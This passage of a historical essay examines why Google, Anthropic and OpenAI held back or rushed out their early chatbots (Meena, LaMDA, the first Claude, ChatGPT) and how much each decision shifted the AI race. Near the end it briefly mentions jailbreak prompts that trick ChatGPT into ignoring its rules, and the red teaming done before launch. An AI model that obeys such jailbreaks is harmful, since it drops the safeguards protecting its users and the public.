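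Others think the main motive was money. In *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, which Google had bought, said the company was unwilling to undermine its existing revenue and business models, rather than cautious. He knew the project, since the LaMDA paper thanks him for his help, but he was again speaking about a company he had left. Google did have a large business to protect. Kahn (2023), in *Inside Google’s scramble to reinvent its $160 billion search business*, describes the problem as competing in chatbots without destroying search advertising. Google earns money when people click on advertisements beside its search results, and a chatbot that answers a question directly gives them less reason to click on anything.

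Protecting search advertising income would not count as restraint, and it doesn't explain all the refusals. Giving a few outside researchers access to Meena would hardly have reduced that income, yet Google refused even a limited release. Advertising better explains why Google kept a chatbot out of its search engine. But the two motives overlap, because search advertising depends on people's trust in Google. Fox Business's sources said executives feared that a public demonstration could damage both the advertising business and that trust.

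Google's leaders also said the product was not good enough. If so, Google had less to hold back, because the product was not yet ready. The experience of Robin Sloan, a novelist and early outside user of Google's writing assistant, gives this some support. He told Fortune (2023) that it was impressive at first but kept "disappointing you" in many small ways, and he soon decided it was of little use to him. Yet OpenAI released ChatGPT with similar faults, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly warned against relying on it for anything important. LaMDA may therefore have fallen short of Google's standard for a product and still have been no worse than what OpenAI was willing to release.

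Google may also have underestimated demand. Shazeer told Business Insider that large companies weighed the risk of launching a chatbot that could say anything against the potential gain. According to the article, he believed Google did not expect a chatbot to become popular enough to justify the risk. Pichai has since conceded that the opportunity was not "fully obvious". If Google held back because it expected little from the product, it made a commercial mistake that a competitor's success would quickly correct.

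Google's later behaviour suggests that safety rules were not the only obstacle to release. It announced its chatbot Bard in February 2023, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, and said that because of the excitement it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect. Competition had plainly changed how much imperfection Google would tolerate, though it may also have made LaMDA somewhat safer in the meantime, and it did report improvements over the years. The early refusals showed some real restraint, at least on Nemade's account, but by late 2022 Google's caution depended heavily on nobody else having a successful chatbot.

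### Could LaMDA have been ChatGPT?

The case for a long delay assumes that Meena or LaMDA was comparable to ChatGPT. Differences in training are the first reason to doubt this. OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT to give answers that people preferred. Google had people assess LaMDA for different qualities. *Deanthropomorphising NLP* (2022) explains that the labels covered whether an output was sensible, specific, interesting, safe and grounded in outside knowledge. Several of these qualities make for good conversation, but the labels do not directly measure whether the chatbot has done what the user asked, such as rewriting a letter or correcting a program.

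In an April 2026 interview on Cheeky Pint, Stripe co-founder John Collison's podcast, Pichai similarly said that Google had limited LaMDA in AI Test Kitchen because it lacked a version fully trained with RLHF. He said the version he saw was "a lot more toxic" and that Google could not possibly have released it at the time. OpenAI did not publish its full account of using RLHF on GPT-3 until March 2022, so Google could have released a chatbot trained this way in 2020 or 2021 only if it had developed an equivalent method itself.

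LaMDA had one advantage in factual accuracy, because it could look up information with external tools, while ChatGPT at launch relied on what it had learned in training. Still, people who used products built on LaMDA's technology told the *Journal* that they sometimes got fictional restaurants when they asked for recommendations. These anecdotes can't establish which system made more mistakes. But ChatGPT reached a million users by early December despite its own errors, so inaccuracy alone would not have kept LaMDA from becoming popular.

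Cost would not have ruled out a limited release either. At two bytes per parameter, Meena needed about 5 gigabytes of memory, compared with about 350 for a model the size of GPT-3. LaMDA was more demanding. Shazeer recalls moving the chatbot to "giant models". Serving it to all 500 million Assistant users would have been a far bigger undertaking than launching ChatGPT. But Google could have used a waiting list, as OpenAI did for GPT-3, and it was unusually well equipped to run large models. According to Pichai, it had begun designing its own AI chips years earlier because it did not have enough computing capacity to offer speech recognition to two billion people.

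If Google had released Meena in 2020, the public would therefore probably have had an entertaining companion that was little help with most practical tasks. LaMDA would have been a better companion in 2021. Character.AI, from two of the same developers, gives some idea of how people might have received LaMDA. It quickly attracted users but drew a much smaller reaction than ChatGPT did two months later. The comparison is imperfect because a small start-up gets less attention than Google, and Character.AI's founders chose to concentrate on role-play.

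If LaMDA in May 2021 was as good as Character.AI was when it opened, Google's holdback kept that kind of chatbot from the public for about 16 months. LaMDA would probably not have matched ChatGPT in 2021, so the delay to a chatbot at ChatGPT's level should be counted from when Google could have had a version that followed instructions well. Google had the language model, the staff and the chips, and in March 2022 OpenAI published its method for training models to follow instructions. It seems possible that Google could have had a capable chatbot by the autumn of 2022, which would make the delay a few months at most. If Pichai is right about the state of LaMDA, there may have been no delay.

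This calculation may understate the delay Google caused, because it assumes that the earlier refusals did not affect when a capable chatbot was ready. If Google had opened Meena to outsiders in 2020, it would have learned what people wanted from a chatbot and where Meena failed. OpenAI had this kind of information in its customers' prompts. Google might then have worked out that people wanted help more than banter, and it might have reached ChatGPT's level in 2021 or early 2022. In that case, the 2020 refusals delayed a capable chatbot by delaying the work needed to build it.

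How much an early release would have helped Google depends on whether it lacked data or the idea of training on human preferences. Google already had questions from the public through its search engine, and the Assistant team was testing LaMDA on users' requests. Public use also doesn't automatically turn a conversation partner into an assistant. Character.AI still consisted of chatbots playing characters after about six months of public use. However, a company preparing for a public launch has a much stronger reason to remove toxic answers and make a model follow instructions than one with a research prototype. An early release could plausibly have brought a capable chatbot forward by some months, but by a year or more only if Google had also discovered OpenAI's training method early.

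### When Google would have launched by itself

Pichai has twice estimated how far Google was from launching a chatbot. NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too* quotes him as saying at Dreamforce, Salesforce's annual event, in October 2025 that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". He said the chatbot still had many problems and had not reached a level that people would accept from Google. He also said that ChatGPT's launch had excited him because he knew that "the window had shifted".

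Some press accounts of Sundar Pichai's April 2026 interview on Cheeky Pint make the delay sound more deliberate than the transcript does. The Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026) reports him as arguing that Google chose not to release its technology first. In the transcript, Pichai says Google had a higher standard for product quality, which implies a choice, but he also says that an acceptable version did not exist and that "we were figuring out how to get it out". He imagines an alternative world in which Google shipped the product "nine months later or something like that", presumably counting from ChatGPT's launch, though he doesn't say so.

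The transcript is also more reliable than the coverage on smaller points. PPC Land, a marketing news site, says Pichai described ChatGPT's release as "a little bit of a buried launch", but the phrase came from Elad Gil, an investor who was interviewing him alongside Collison.

Taken literally, Pichai's two estimates put an unprompted Google launch somewhere between early 2023 and about August of that year. The remarks are loose, and he made them about three years after the event, with a reason to show that Google had been close behind. Some earlier facts support him. AI Test Kitchen was at least a public trial, and Elizabeth Reid, Google's vice president of search, said that the company had been demonstrating search products with generative AI internally since early 2022. Pichai also told employees at the December meeting that Google had "a lot" planned for 2023, but ChatGPT was already out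 by then. The internal demonstrations were weak evidence of a coming launch, because Google had been demonstrating its chatbot internally for years. Dean recalled that employees had used it for lunchtime conversations during the pandemic.

Shazeer's account implies a much longer wait. In an interview with the venture-capital firm a16z, he said the chatbot had been an "internal viral sensation", but that he and De Freitas had realised there was "too much brand risk in large companies to ever launch anything fun". He had left Google to start a competitor, so he had an interest in describing large companies as unable to launch products.

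Shazeer and Pichai may both be right, because they describe different times. Shazeer left in 2021, after years of refusals and without a promise that Google would ever release LaMDA. Pichai's estimates concern late 2022, after Google had begun a small public trial. They also judged the chatbot by different standards, since engineers could enjoy a system that was still too toxic for Google to release under its name. If Google had become more willing to release it between those dates, it might have launched the chatbot in 2023 even without ChatGPT, but it might also have postponed again. Lemoine's claims had apparently stopped one possible release, and without ChatGPT, Google would have been under less pressure to go ahead after another controversy.

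### What the published research gave to rivals

While Google withheld its chatbots, it published a good deal about how to build them. Its most important contribution was the Transformer, which its researchers published in 2017 and OpenAI used for the whole GPT series. But that was years before Google refused to release Meena, so OpenAI would have had the Transformer whatever Google decided about chatbots.

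In the Meena paper, Google's researchers compared versions of the model by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. Differences in perplexity accounted for about 93% of the variation in human ratings of the chatbot's conversation. A developer could therefore improve a chatbot's conversation by improving its predictions, which a computer can check quickly without paying human judges. The researchers suggested that better prediction might bring human-level scores within reach. Within three months, the developers of a competing chatbot were comparing their model with Meena, even though they had neither Meena itself nor the full test.

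OpenAI probably gained less from Meena and LaMDA themselves. It was already convinced that larger models would be better, and the method it used to turn GPT-3.5 into ChatGPT came mainly from its own research. Every competitor could learn from the papers that Google had a promising chatbot it was not selling, but nobody has shown whether this made OpenAI speed up or slow down.

LaMDA's developers carried knowledge of it out of Google more directly than papers did. Shazeer and De Freitas had years of experience that no paper could fully convey, and they left because Google would not release the chatbot. The refusal thus helped create Character.AI, which released a similar product to the public before Google did. If executives had agreed to a public demonstration in 2021, the pair might well have stayed, and a chatbot like Character.AI's would probably have reached the public earlier and under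 Google's name.

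## Anthropic's first Claude

Anthropic had a working chatbot months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its leaders say they held it back deliberately. It was little more than a year old and had no search business or famous brand to protect, so Google's commercial reasons for waiting did not apply. Its founders knew how to build such a system and, according to Anthropic, had led the training of GPT-3 at OpenAI. In February 2026 Dario Amodei, its chief executive, claimed that the decision to wait had probably gained the world a few months. Whether it did depends first on when Claude was ready, and the company's leaders have given different impressions of that.

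### What existed in 2022

The earliest account, Anthropic's essay on its safety views of 8 March 2023, puts the training of the first Claude in the spring of 2022. Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 profile for *TIME* magazine, gives a later date, saying that Anthropic, then a firm of roughly 50 people, had just finished training the chatbot in the summer of 2022. Amodei decided against releasing it, Perrigo writes, and ChatGPT came out "some three months later". Since ChatGPT came out on 30 November, Amodei would have decided around the end of August. Summify's *Anthropic Co-founder* (2025), a machine-written summary of an August 2025 interview with Tom Brown, another co-founder, mentions a version of Claude that ran inside the workplace messaging service Slack in mid-2022.

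All three accounts could be right, because a lab finishes a language model before tuning it into a chatbot. Anthropic could have finished the model in the spring and had an impressive chatbot by the summer. The Slack version fits between those dates. In InfoCaptor's *Anthropic Co-founder*, an automatic transcript of the same interview, Brown recalls that his teams at OpenAI and Anthropic communicated entirely on Slack. A chatbot there would have let the whole staff try the model without a website, user accounts or a payment system.

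A public product needs all of those, plus protection against misuse and enough servers for thousands of people at once. Summify gives undeveloped serving infrastructure as one of two reasons Anthropic held Claude back. Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches Claude, a Chatbot To Rival OpenAI's ChatGPT* quotes an Anthropic spokesperson who told TechCrunch in March 2023 that the company had been investing in this infrastructure "for several months", so the work probably began in earnest well after the spring of 2022.

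If Anthropic did not have enough servers in the summer of 2022, Claude was not ready for release when its training ended. But the decision to wait may have caused any shortage, since a company that does not plan to release a chatbot has little reason to prepare for many users. Anthropic could also have started small with a waiting list, as OpenAI had done with GPT-3. A limited release that summer therefore looks feasible, while a public launch would probably have taken some months of extra work.

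### From closed testing to general release

Anthropic gave outsiders access to Claude gradually. Slashdot dates the closed test to late 2022. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude* (2023) describes a few months of private testing with the note-taking company Notion, the question-and-answer site Quora and the search engine DuckDuckGo. Some partners offered Claude to their own users, so some members of the public could use it before they could get it from Anthropic. Quora included it in its chatbot app Poe, and Juni Learning, an online education company, built a tutor on it.

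On 14 March 2023 Anthropic released Claude and a cheaper, faster version called Claude Instant through a chat page and an API. Customers had to request access. According to a 2023 article excerpted on cur.at, only users Anthropic had approved could use the first Claude, and the general public had to wait for Claude 2 on 11 July.

| Event | Date | Time from ChatGPT's launch |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic trains the first Claude | Spring 2022 | 6 to 9 months before |
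| Claude runs in Slack | Mid-2022 | About 5 months before |
| Amodei decides against release, by Perrigo's account | Late summer 2022 | About 3 months before |
| Outside companies begin closed testing | Late 2022 | Around the same time |
| Anthropic releases Claude to approved customers | 14 March 2023 | 3½ months after |
| Anthropic opens Claude 2 to the general public | 11 July 2023 | Just over 7 months after |

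Published descriptions are too vague to establish whether the closed testing began before or after 30 November. Amodei says Anthropic waited until somebody else released a chatbot. If outside companies were already testing Claude in October, Anthropic was preparing a product before it knew that OpenAI would go first. That would not directly contradict him, because testing with a few partners is very different from a public launch, but it would suggest that the holdback would have ended fairly soon anyway.

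### Why Anthropic waited

In its March 2023 essay, Anthropic wrote that it had chosen to use Claude for safety research rather than deploy it publicly, and that it had started offering the model to users once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. The second remark is better evidence of its motive, because a company that did not want to push its competitors forward would wait for the gap to close, while one that only wanted to finish its research would have no reason to mention the gap.

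The rest of the passage supports this reading. Anthropic wrote that it generally did not publish its research on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress, and that it tried to be careful even about demonstrations. Elsewhere in the essay, it warned that rapid progress could set off races in which companies or countries deploy untrustworthy systems. The fear of a race in Amodei's later account was therefore already present in 2023, although Anthropic did not directly give it then as the reason for withholding Claude. In Perrigo's profile it is the main reason, alongside a wish to continue internal safety testing.

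Brown's interview makes the decision sound less like a sacrifice. According to Summify, Anthropic lacked the infrastructure and was also unsure how Claude would affect society. In the InfoCaptor transcript, Brown says the founders did not know at the start whether they would make a product at all. Anthropic hesitated to launch products until ChatGPT's success showed the potential, according to the automatic summary on the same page. Machine summaries are poor evidence of anyone's exact reasons, but if this one is right, Anthropic did not know in the summer of 2022 how much it was giving up. Perrigo's estimate that the decision probably cost the company billions of dollars relies on knowing how popular ChatGPT became.

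All these explanations date from after ChatGPT's success, and Anthropic has benefited from the story. Perrigo reports that many people concerned about AI safety took the decision as a sign that Anthropic put safety before money, and therefore found Amodei more credible than other executives who gave similar warnings. None of this shows that the stated motive was false. Anthropic had a chatbot and did not launch it, when most start-ups in its position would have been eager for the publicity. Its fear of a race was probably sincere, though it was probably not the only reason.

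In 2024 Amodei told Perrigo that he suspected holding Claude back was the right decision, but that it was "not totally clear-cut". He compared his position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. By analogy, each lab gains by releasing its chatbot whether or not its rival does, so both release and start a race, even if both would have preferred to wait.

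Anthropic responded to the dilemma by waiting until another lab released a chatbot before releasing its own. This limited what it could lose by holding back, since it would not keep waiting while competitors took the whole market. It also meant that Anthropic could delay chatbots by no more than its lead over the next lab willing to release one.

### Did the world gain a few months?

Amodei made his claim on an Indian podcast, in an exchange published in full in The Singju Post's *People by WTF w/ Dario Amodei* (2026). The host, Nikhil Kamath, told him that people distrust anyone who claims to be doing good, and suggested that he be more open about seeking profit. Amodei disagreed and asked people to judge Anthropic by its actions. His leading example was the first Claude, which he said the company held back because it feared a release would start an arms race and leave too little time to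 build such systems safely. He said that "the world probably gained a few months" and that Anthropic "probably ceded the lead on consumer AI". He was defending his company's sincerity more than three years after the decision, so he had an interest in making both the benefit and the sacrifice sound large, although he qualified both claims with "probably".

Whether Anthropic's holdback delayed the public arrival of chatbots, and by how long, depends on when it could have opened Claude to everyone. The delay was six months if Anthropic could have done so at the beginning of June 2022, and three months if it could have done so at the end of August. If it needed until December to prepare the servers and finish testing, there was no delay, because ChatGPT was already out.

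Anthropic's pace after ChatGPT makes the shorter estimates more likely. More than six months passed between the start of closed testing in late 2022 and the general release of Claude 2. If Anthropic had started testing with outside companies at the beginning of June 2022 and moved at the same speed, it would have opened Claude to the public in December at the earliest. The comparison is rough, since part of that time went into building Claude 2, which was a new model. But Anthropic also had a strong reason to hurry in 2023, because ChatGPT was already on the market, and it might have been slower otherwise.

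Amodei was talking mainly about the race, however, and a waiting list or a few impressive demonstrations might have been enough to make Google's executives change their plans. But it is far from certain that they would have reacted to Claude as they did to ChatGPT. Character.AI opened its chatbots to the public in September 2022 without setting off a race, though Claude may have been more useful for practical work and so more alarming to competitors. Anthropic was also a small start-up with limited means to serve users. Suppose there was an even chance that releasing Claude at the end of August would have started the race. The expected gain from waiting until 30 November is then half of three months, or about six weeks. The even chance is only an illustration, but any real doubt about the reaction reduces the expected gain.

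Amodei also called the situation "kind of a one-time overhang". The phrase makes more sense as a description of the whole industry in 2022, when several labs had chatbots or could soon have built them, and the public had hardly used any. NDTV took it to mean that Anthropic briefly had an edge, but Amodei added that a couple of other companies could also see how powerful the models were, so the edge sounds less exclusive. The opportunity was one-time because ChatGPT showed every lab how many people wanted a chatbot, and no lab could keep that from the others again.

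On this reading, holding back Claude gained time but also made the overhang larger. Perrigo points out that ChatGPT made regulators pay attention to risks that Amodei had been warning about for years. Governments therefore had less reason to prepare during any months gained before the race. Someone who thinks public awareness is the main route to regulation might think releasing Claude earlier would have been safer.

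The value of the extra time also depends on how researchers used it. Anthropic wrote that some safety methods only work on large models, including Constitutional AI, in which a model checks its own answers against a written set of principles. A private Claude was useful for developing such methods. But Anthropic could have done much of this research while selling Claude, as it has since, so holding Claude back mainly gained time before competition became intense. A few months is short for a research programme, and Amodei did not identify any result that depended on the delay.

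His claim about the consumer market is harder to test. A launch in the summer of 2022 would have given Anthropic the publicity that went to OpenAI. But Anthropic would also have needed money to serve the users it attracted, and OpenAI had far more, including a $1 billion deal with Microsoft. Anthropic also took more than seven months after ChatGPT's launch to open Claude to everyone. Fear of starting a race can't explain that wait, because the race had already begun. Summify credits a much later model, Claude 3.5, with the company's first clear commercial success, chiefly because it was good at writing code. In the podcast, Amodei described Anthropic as a company that serves other businesses. By holding Claude back, Anthropic probably lost a chance to lead the consumer market, but it did not give up a lead it already had.

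### Word of Claude reaches OpenAI

Holding back a product has less effect on a race if competitors find out about it anyway. After Anthropic published its essay in March 2023, critics who were worried about AI risk raised this objection in an online discussion. One of them understood that OpenAI employees had learned what Claude could do before ChatGPT came out, and guessed that OpenAI had developed ChatGPT in large part because someone there had seen or heard about an impressive demonstration of Claude. The critic considered this the likeliest of many possible explanations but gave it a probability of only about 30%, and did not say where the information came from.

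Amodei's remark that other companies could see the power of the models does not settle the matter, because he may have meant either that they had seen Claude or that they could tell from their own models what a chatbot would be able to do. OpenAI could tell this from its own models in any case, since it had published the RLHF method and was using it on them. It would therefore have learned little about how to build a chatbot from a demonstration of Claude, but it could have learned that a competitor already had one good enough to launch, which would have been a reason to hurry.

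A leak would reduce what Anthropic achieved by holding Claude back, but the size of the loss depends on the comparison. Suppose, as an invented example, that Claude was ready on 1 September 2022, and that rumours about it led OpenAI to launch ChatGPT at the end of November instead of the end of February 2023. Holding Claude back would still have delayed the public release of such a chatbot by three months, compared with releasing Claude in September. Perfect secrecy would have delayed it by six. But if Anthropic had never built Claude, ChatGPT would have arrived three months later than it did. Holding Claude back would therefore have slowed the race, even though building it had sped the race up.

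A defender of Anthropic made a similar distinction in reply. The defender argued that OpenAI perhaps did feel pressure from Claude, but Anthropic had still refrained from rushing out a product that could have brought it investment and attention. In the defender's view, OpenAI had chosen to release ChatGPT and was responsible for the excitement that followed. The defender ranked the options by how much they speed up AI development, from least to most: building nothing, building a system in complete secrecy, building one that competitors hear about, publicizing it through demonstrations, and fully releasing it with publicity.

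By that ranking, Anthropic's choice was better than a launch but not the most cautious one available. Another participant accepted the ranking but warned against praising a company merely for avoiding the worst options, since the one it chose could still be bad. The defender's argument is persuasive as a judgement of Anthropic's conduct, because declining to race is still restraint if a competitor races anyway. However, it does not address the objection about the effect. If the rumour brought ChatGPT forward by several months, Anthropic helped to start the race early despite its restraint. The best evidence of whether the rumour had that effect would come from OpenAI's decisions in the autumn of 2022.

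### Training went on

Anthropic held back its chatbot but kept building stronger models. In the essay, it gave several reasons why safety researchers need models near the frontier. The most serious dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability, and researchers have to see how safety methods change as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, somebody has to produce convincing evidence of it. Anthropic admitted a difficult trade-off, because research done for safety could hasten the deployment of dangerous technology.

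Anthropic considered a limit on training. In a recorded conversation among its co-founders, one recalls discussing the idea in late 2022 with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. They first wondered whether to stop making models larger at a certain point until researchers had solved particular safety problems. A single stopping point seemed strange to them, so they turned to a series of thresholds. At each one, a lab would test what its model could do and adopt stricter safety and security measures. The idea grew into Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets conditions for further development. In 2022, Anthropic set no comparable conditions for the first Claude and restricted only who could use it.

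Some people who followed the company closely believed that it had a broader policy of training models at or near the frontier but releasing only those weaker than the best on the market. The first two versions of Claude were consistent with this, but Claude 3 was by some measures the most capable system available to the public when Anthropic released it in March 2024, as Perrigo notes. The restraint of 2022 thus lasted through the early part of the race, and Anthropic was always free to keep up with the frontier in private.

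Holding Claude back could still have slowed Anthropic's research indirectly, by depriving it of revenue and of data about what users wanted. Withholding its research results probably did more to slow other labs, which had less to copy from Anthropic than from Google's papers on Meena and LaMDA. Both effects were likely small over a few months in 2022. Anthropic had investors' money and was able to train Claude without selling it.

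Holding back a model became harder as models grew more expensive. Amodei told Perrigo that Claude 3 had cost between $30 million and $300 million to train. He expected frontier models in 2024 to cost around $1 billion, and on that trend the next generation would cost about $10 billion. A start-up can keep paying such sums only if it has customers, or investors who expect it to find some. In 2022 Anthropic could keep a chatbot off the market for months with little disruption to its research, but a company that did the same with a $10 billion model would soon be short of money to train the next one.

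## OpenAI's early release of ChatGPT

OpenAI also had an unreleased chatbot, which it set aside in the autumn of 2022. At one point it considered waiting until March 2023 to launch an assistant. Then, in mid-November, it gave its staff about two weeks to release ChatGPT. Several journalists have reported that OpenAI hurried because it feared competitors, and two of them trace the hurry to a rumour about Anthropic. If those two are right, Anthropic's unreleased chatbot helped start the race that Anthropic says it wanted to avoid.

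### A chatbot on the shelf

ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT, a December 2021 OpenAI project that searched the internet and wrote answers, according to The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024). The developers liked its conversational form and built a similar interface for GPT-3.5, called "Chat with GPT-3.5". Its original purpose was research, as Kahn (2023) explains in *The inside story of ChatGPT*. OpenAI wanted to use people's reactions to each answer to train its language models.

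Early trials were discouraging. OpenAI demonstrated a chatbot in 2022 at Build, Microsoft's developer conference, and hardly anyone noticed. The team then shared a prototype with about 50 friends and relatives. Liam Fedus, a researcher on the project, told The Verge that roughly a tenth of them used it every day, though two start-up founders talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, recalled in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that the company had to pay about 200 testers. He told Kahn that testers were unsure what to talk to the chatbot about.

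OpenAI therefore tried to build chatbots for experts in particular fields, but it lacked suitable training data. *Forbes* reported in February 2023 that Sam Altman and his colleagues had shelved the general chatbot in autumn 2022, then revived it that November after the specialised ones failed to catch on inside the company (quoted in Willison, 2025). "None of us were that enamored by it," Brockman told the magazine.

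OpenAI briefly held back its own chatbot, mostly for lack of enthusiasm. John Schulman, the co-founder who was working on the chat interface, said that outsiders had been testing earlier versions for a few months before the launch (Heaven, 2023, *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*). OpenAI could probably have released a rough version to the public somewhat earlier, at least to as many people as its limited computing capacity allowed.

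A separate group at OpenAI was working on a "super-assistant" that would use the company's most advanced models. Four people familiar with the matter described both projects to Reuters for a June 2026 report, which Inside Retail reprinted. They said OpenAI officials had at one point considered launching a chat assistant in March 2023 with GPT-4, the successor to GPT-3.5. Some of the ChatGPT team also wanted to wait for GPT-4, or at least for a more polished product, because they had watched other companies' half-finished chatbots fail.

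### The rumour about Anthropic

Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* published an early account of OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT in February 2023. According to Willison's summary of the article in his post *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, OpenAI released ChatGPT mainly so that other companies would not upstage it. The Verge also cites the *Times* as reporting that some of the team feared competitors would reach the market first. Roose attributed his figures for ChatGPT's use to two people with knowledge of them, but they may not have been his sources for the decision.

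*Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI by the journalist Karen Hao, identifies the competitor as Anthropic. OpenAI had heard that Anthropic would soon launch a chatbot, but Hao found that no launch was imminent. She has interviewed far more people than the other two accounts mention. An *Atlantic* article adapted from the book draws on interviews with more than 90 current and former OpenAI employees, including executives, according to Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*. An earlier *Atlantic* article she wrote with Charlie Warzel drew on ten (Hendrix, 2023, *The Saga at OpenAI*). However, the interviews covered several years of the company's history, and only some of the interviewees would have known why OpenAI launched ChatGPT when it did.

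Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) relies on four unnamed people for its account of the decision. They said rumours of Anthropic's project reached OpenAI in mid-November and that Altman immediately told staff to get a chatbot ready as quickly as possible. One of them recalled the message as "we got to ship this in two weeks".

In all three accounts, OpenAI hurried because of competitors, and Hao and Reuters both identify the competitor as Anthropic. Some of the same people may have spoken to more than one of the journalists, so the accounts may not be independent. Reuters' sources were also speaking three and a half years after the events, when the rivalry between the companies had become bitter and public. But Roose's article appeared only two months after the launch, so the later rivalry is unlikely to have led people to invent the whole explanation.

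Anthropic's later actions support Hao's finding. It had strong reason to hurry after ChatGPT's success, yet it didn't offer Claude even to approved customers until the middle of March. It would hardly have needed that long if it had been about to launch in November. OpenAI may have heard that a few outside companies were testing Claude in late 2022 and mistaken the closed test for preparations for a launch. Nobody has established where the rumour came from, but this would explain how it could be right that Anthropic had a chatbot and still give the wrong launch date.

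OpenAI reacted to what it believed Anthropic was about to do. Anthropic's leaders say the company had decided to let somebody else go first, but it had not told its competitors. If Anthropic had announced this decision in the summer of 2022, OpenAI would have had less reason to hurry, provided it believed Anthropic. But the announcement would also have revealed that Anthropic had a chatbot worth holding back.

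### Other explanations for the launch

People at OpenAI usually give different reasons. Fedus and Christina Kim, another researcher, told The Verge that Schulman had the deciding vote, and that he and Altman thought it important to get AI into people's hands quickly. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told CNBC that the executive team spent an entire meeting, weeks before the launch, discussing whether to release ChatGPT at all. He said OpenAI had few chips to spare at the time and saw itself as a maker of tools for developers and businesses. According to OODA Loop's summary of the interview, Altman favoured "just trying it".

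Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven that the company regarded ChatGPT as a "research preview" and wanted the public's feedback to help fix its flaws. Brockman has described the launch as a rehearsal for GPT-4, because OpenAI wanted a tested system for serving many users before it released the stronger model. According to Capital Brief, OpenAI also wanted the public to learn gradually how advanced AI had become.

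Fundraising and excitement about generative AI may also have influenced the decision. Kahn points out that OpenAI was raising a large sum from investors at the time, although the company says this was a coincidence. *Forbes* linked the change of mind partly to excitement about the image generator Stable Diffusion.

Most of these motives explain why OpenAI would want to release a chatbot at some point, but not why it had to be ready in two weeks. OpenAI could have collected feedback or tested its servers just as well in January. Instead, the team cancelled its Thanksgiving plans. Nick Turley, ChatGPT's head of product, said he would not have wanted to launch so close to a holiday if he had expected a success. Fear of a competitor fits this schedule better than a wish to run an experiment.

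The two sets of explanations still differ on who made the decision. Reuters reported that Altman gave an order after hearing the rumour, while Fedus and Kim say Schulman chose the date. Altman may have demanded speed and left Schulman to judge whether the program was good enough. Employees speaking on the record for their company also have a reason to stress its mission and omit its fear of a competitor.

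OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, about three and a half months after ChatGPT. If it would otherwise have launched its assistant that day, the rumour brought a capable chatbot to the public three and a half months early. But officials had only considered a March launch, and without the pressure it could have slipped further. It could also have come sooner, because Schulman and Altman favoured an early release and a rehearsal for GPT-4 had to come before GPT-4 itself. If they would have secured a January launch anyway, the rumour brought it forward by only a month or two.

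The critic who suspected in 2023 that a demonstration of Claude led to ChatGPT was therefore partly right. OpenAI did react to news of Anthropic's chatbot, but the news affected the launch date far more than the product. OpenAI had been working on its own chatbot since early 2022, and Kim says that much of the system already existed when the two weeks began.

The rumour also took away part of what Anthropic gained by waiting. If OpenAI would otherwise have launched in mid-March, the rumour cut the public's wait for a chatbot from six and a half months to three, counting from the end of August.

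### Two weeks for ChatGPT, seven months for GPT-4

While OpenAI was hurrying ChatGPT out, it held back a much better model, GPT-4. Brockman told Stratechery that GPT-4 had finished training in "August or so" and that OpenAI had delayed its launch by six months, though August to mid-March is closer to seven. He said that its importance was obvious from the first conversation. It could answer almost any question sensibly, and it got the top mark in the Advanced Placement biology exam, which American pupils take for university credit.

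OpenAI used the time to test the model and prepare for its users. GPT-4 was in beta testing in January 2023, according to Kahn, and OpenAI was also developing additions such as web browsing and a tool for running code. ChatGPT's unexpected popularity then gave the company the practice Brockman had wanted, on a far larger scale. The login system could not handle the number of people signing up. The software that ran the model was inefficient, so engineers replaced parts of it with faster versions the researchers had already written.

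ChatGPT's users also showed OpenAI what people would try with a chatbot. Many of the worst answers came from jailbreaks, prompts that trick a chatbot into ignoring its rules. OpenAI added these prompts to its training and testing data. Agarwal said in March 2023 that everything the company was seeing would feed into a future model. Her remarks appeared eleven days before GPT-4's release, so it is unclear how much of this material reached GPT-4.

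ChatGPT itself had much less preparation. Kim recalls that nobody had tested its security when the final sprint began, so the team concentrated on red teaming, or deliberately trying to make the system misbehave. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on making models do what users want, told Heaven that "everybody at OpenAI sat down and tried to break the model", with help from outside groups. This is hard to reconcile with *The Atlantic*'s report, based on interviews with employees and quoted by Willison (2023), that many staff members who were not directly involved, including some who worked on safety, did not realise the launch had happened.

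OpenAI thought a short check was enough because GPT-3.5 was already available. Agarwal said the company had not seen ChatGPT as a completely new risk, since GPT-3.5 produced the same kinds of unwanted answers. Schulman said limited tests had shown ChatGPT to be somewhat more factual and safer than other models. This reasoning was sound enough as an assessment of the model but weaker as a case for the launch, because the same faults do more harm when they reach millions of people, and OpenAI had not prepared for that many users.

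The rumour seems to have brought the chatbot's release forward but not GPT-4's. OpenAI had considered releasing GPT-4 and an assistant together in March 2023, and GPT-4 did come out that month. Until then, the public was using a model well behind OpenAI's best. Some people may have used GPT-4 early without knowing it, since many observers suspected that it was behind the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine Bing. OpenAI would confirm only that Bing ran on one of its "next-generation models".

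Having GPT-4 also distorted OpenAI's judgement of ChatGPT. Brockman said that whenever the company has a new model, its staff see only the flaws in the previous one, and that he had wrongly assumed nobody would want GPT-3.5. A lab that keeps its best model to itself may underestimate how much its older models would impress people who have never used any of them.

### A million users in five days

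OpenAI's staff had modest expectations for ChatGPT. In an internal poll, most guessed that it would get between 10,000 and 50,000 users, and when somebody suggested a million, colleagues called it wildly optimistic. *The Atlantic* described a betting pool on the number of users in the first week, in which the highest guess was 100,000. Brockman expected at most one Twitter thread with 5,000 likes, according to Business Insider's *OpenAI's president had no idea ChatGPT would be such a hit* (2023). Altman said afterwards that he had expected about a tenth of the reaction it got.

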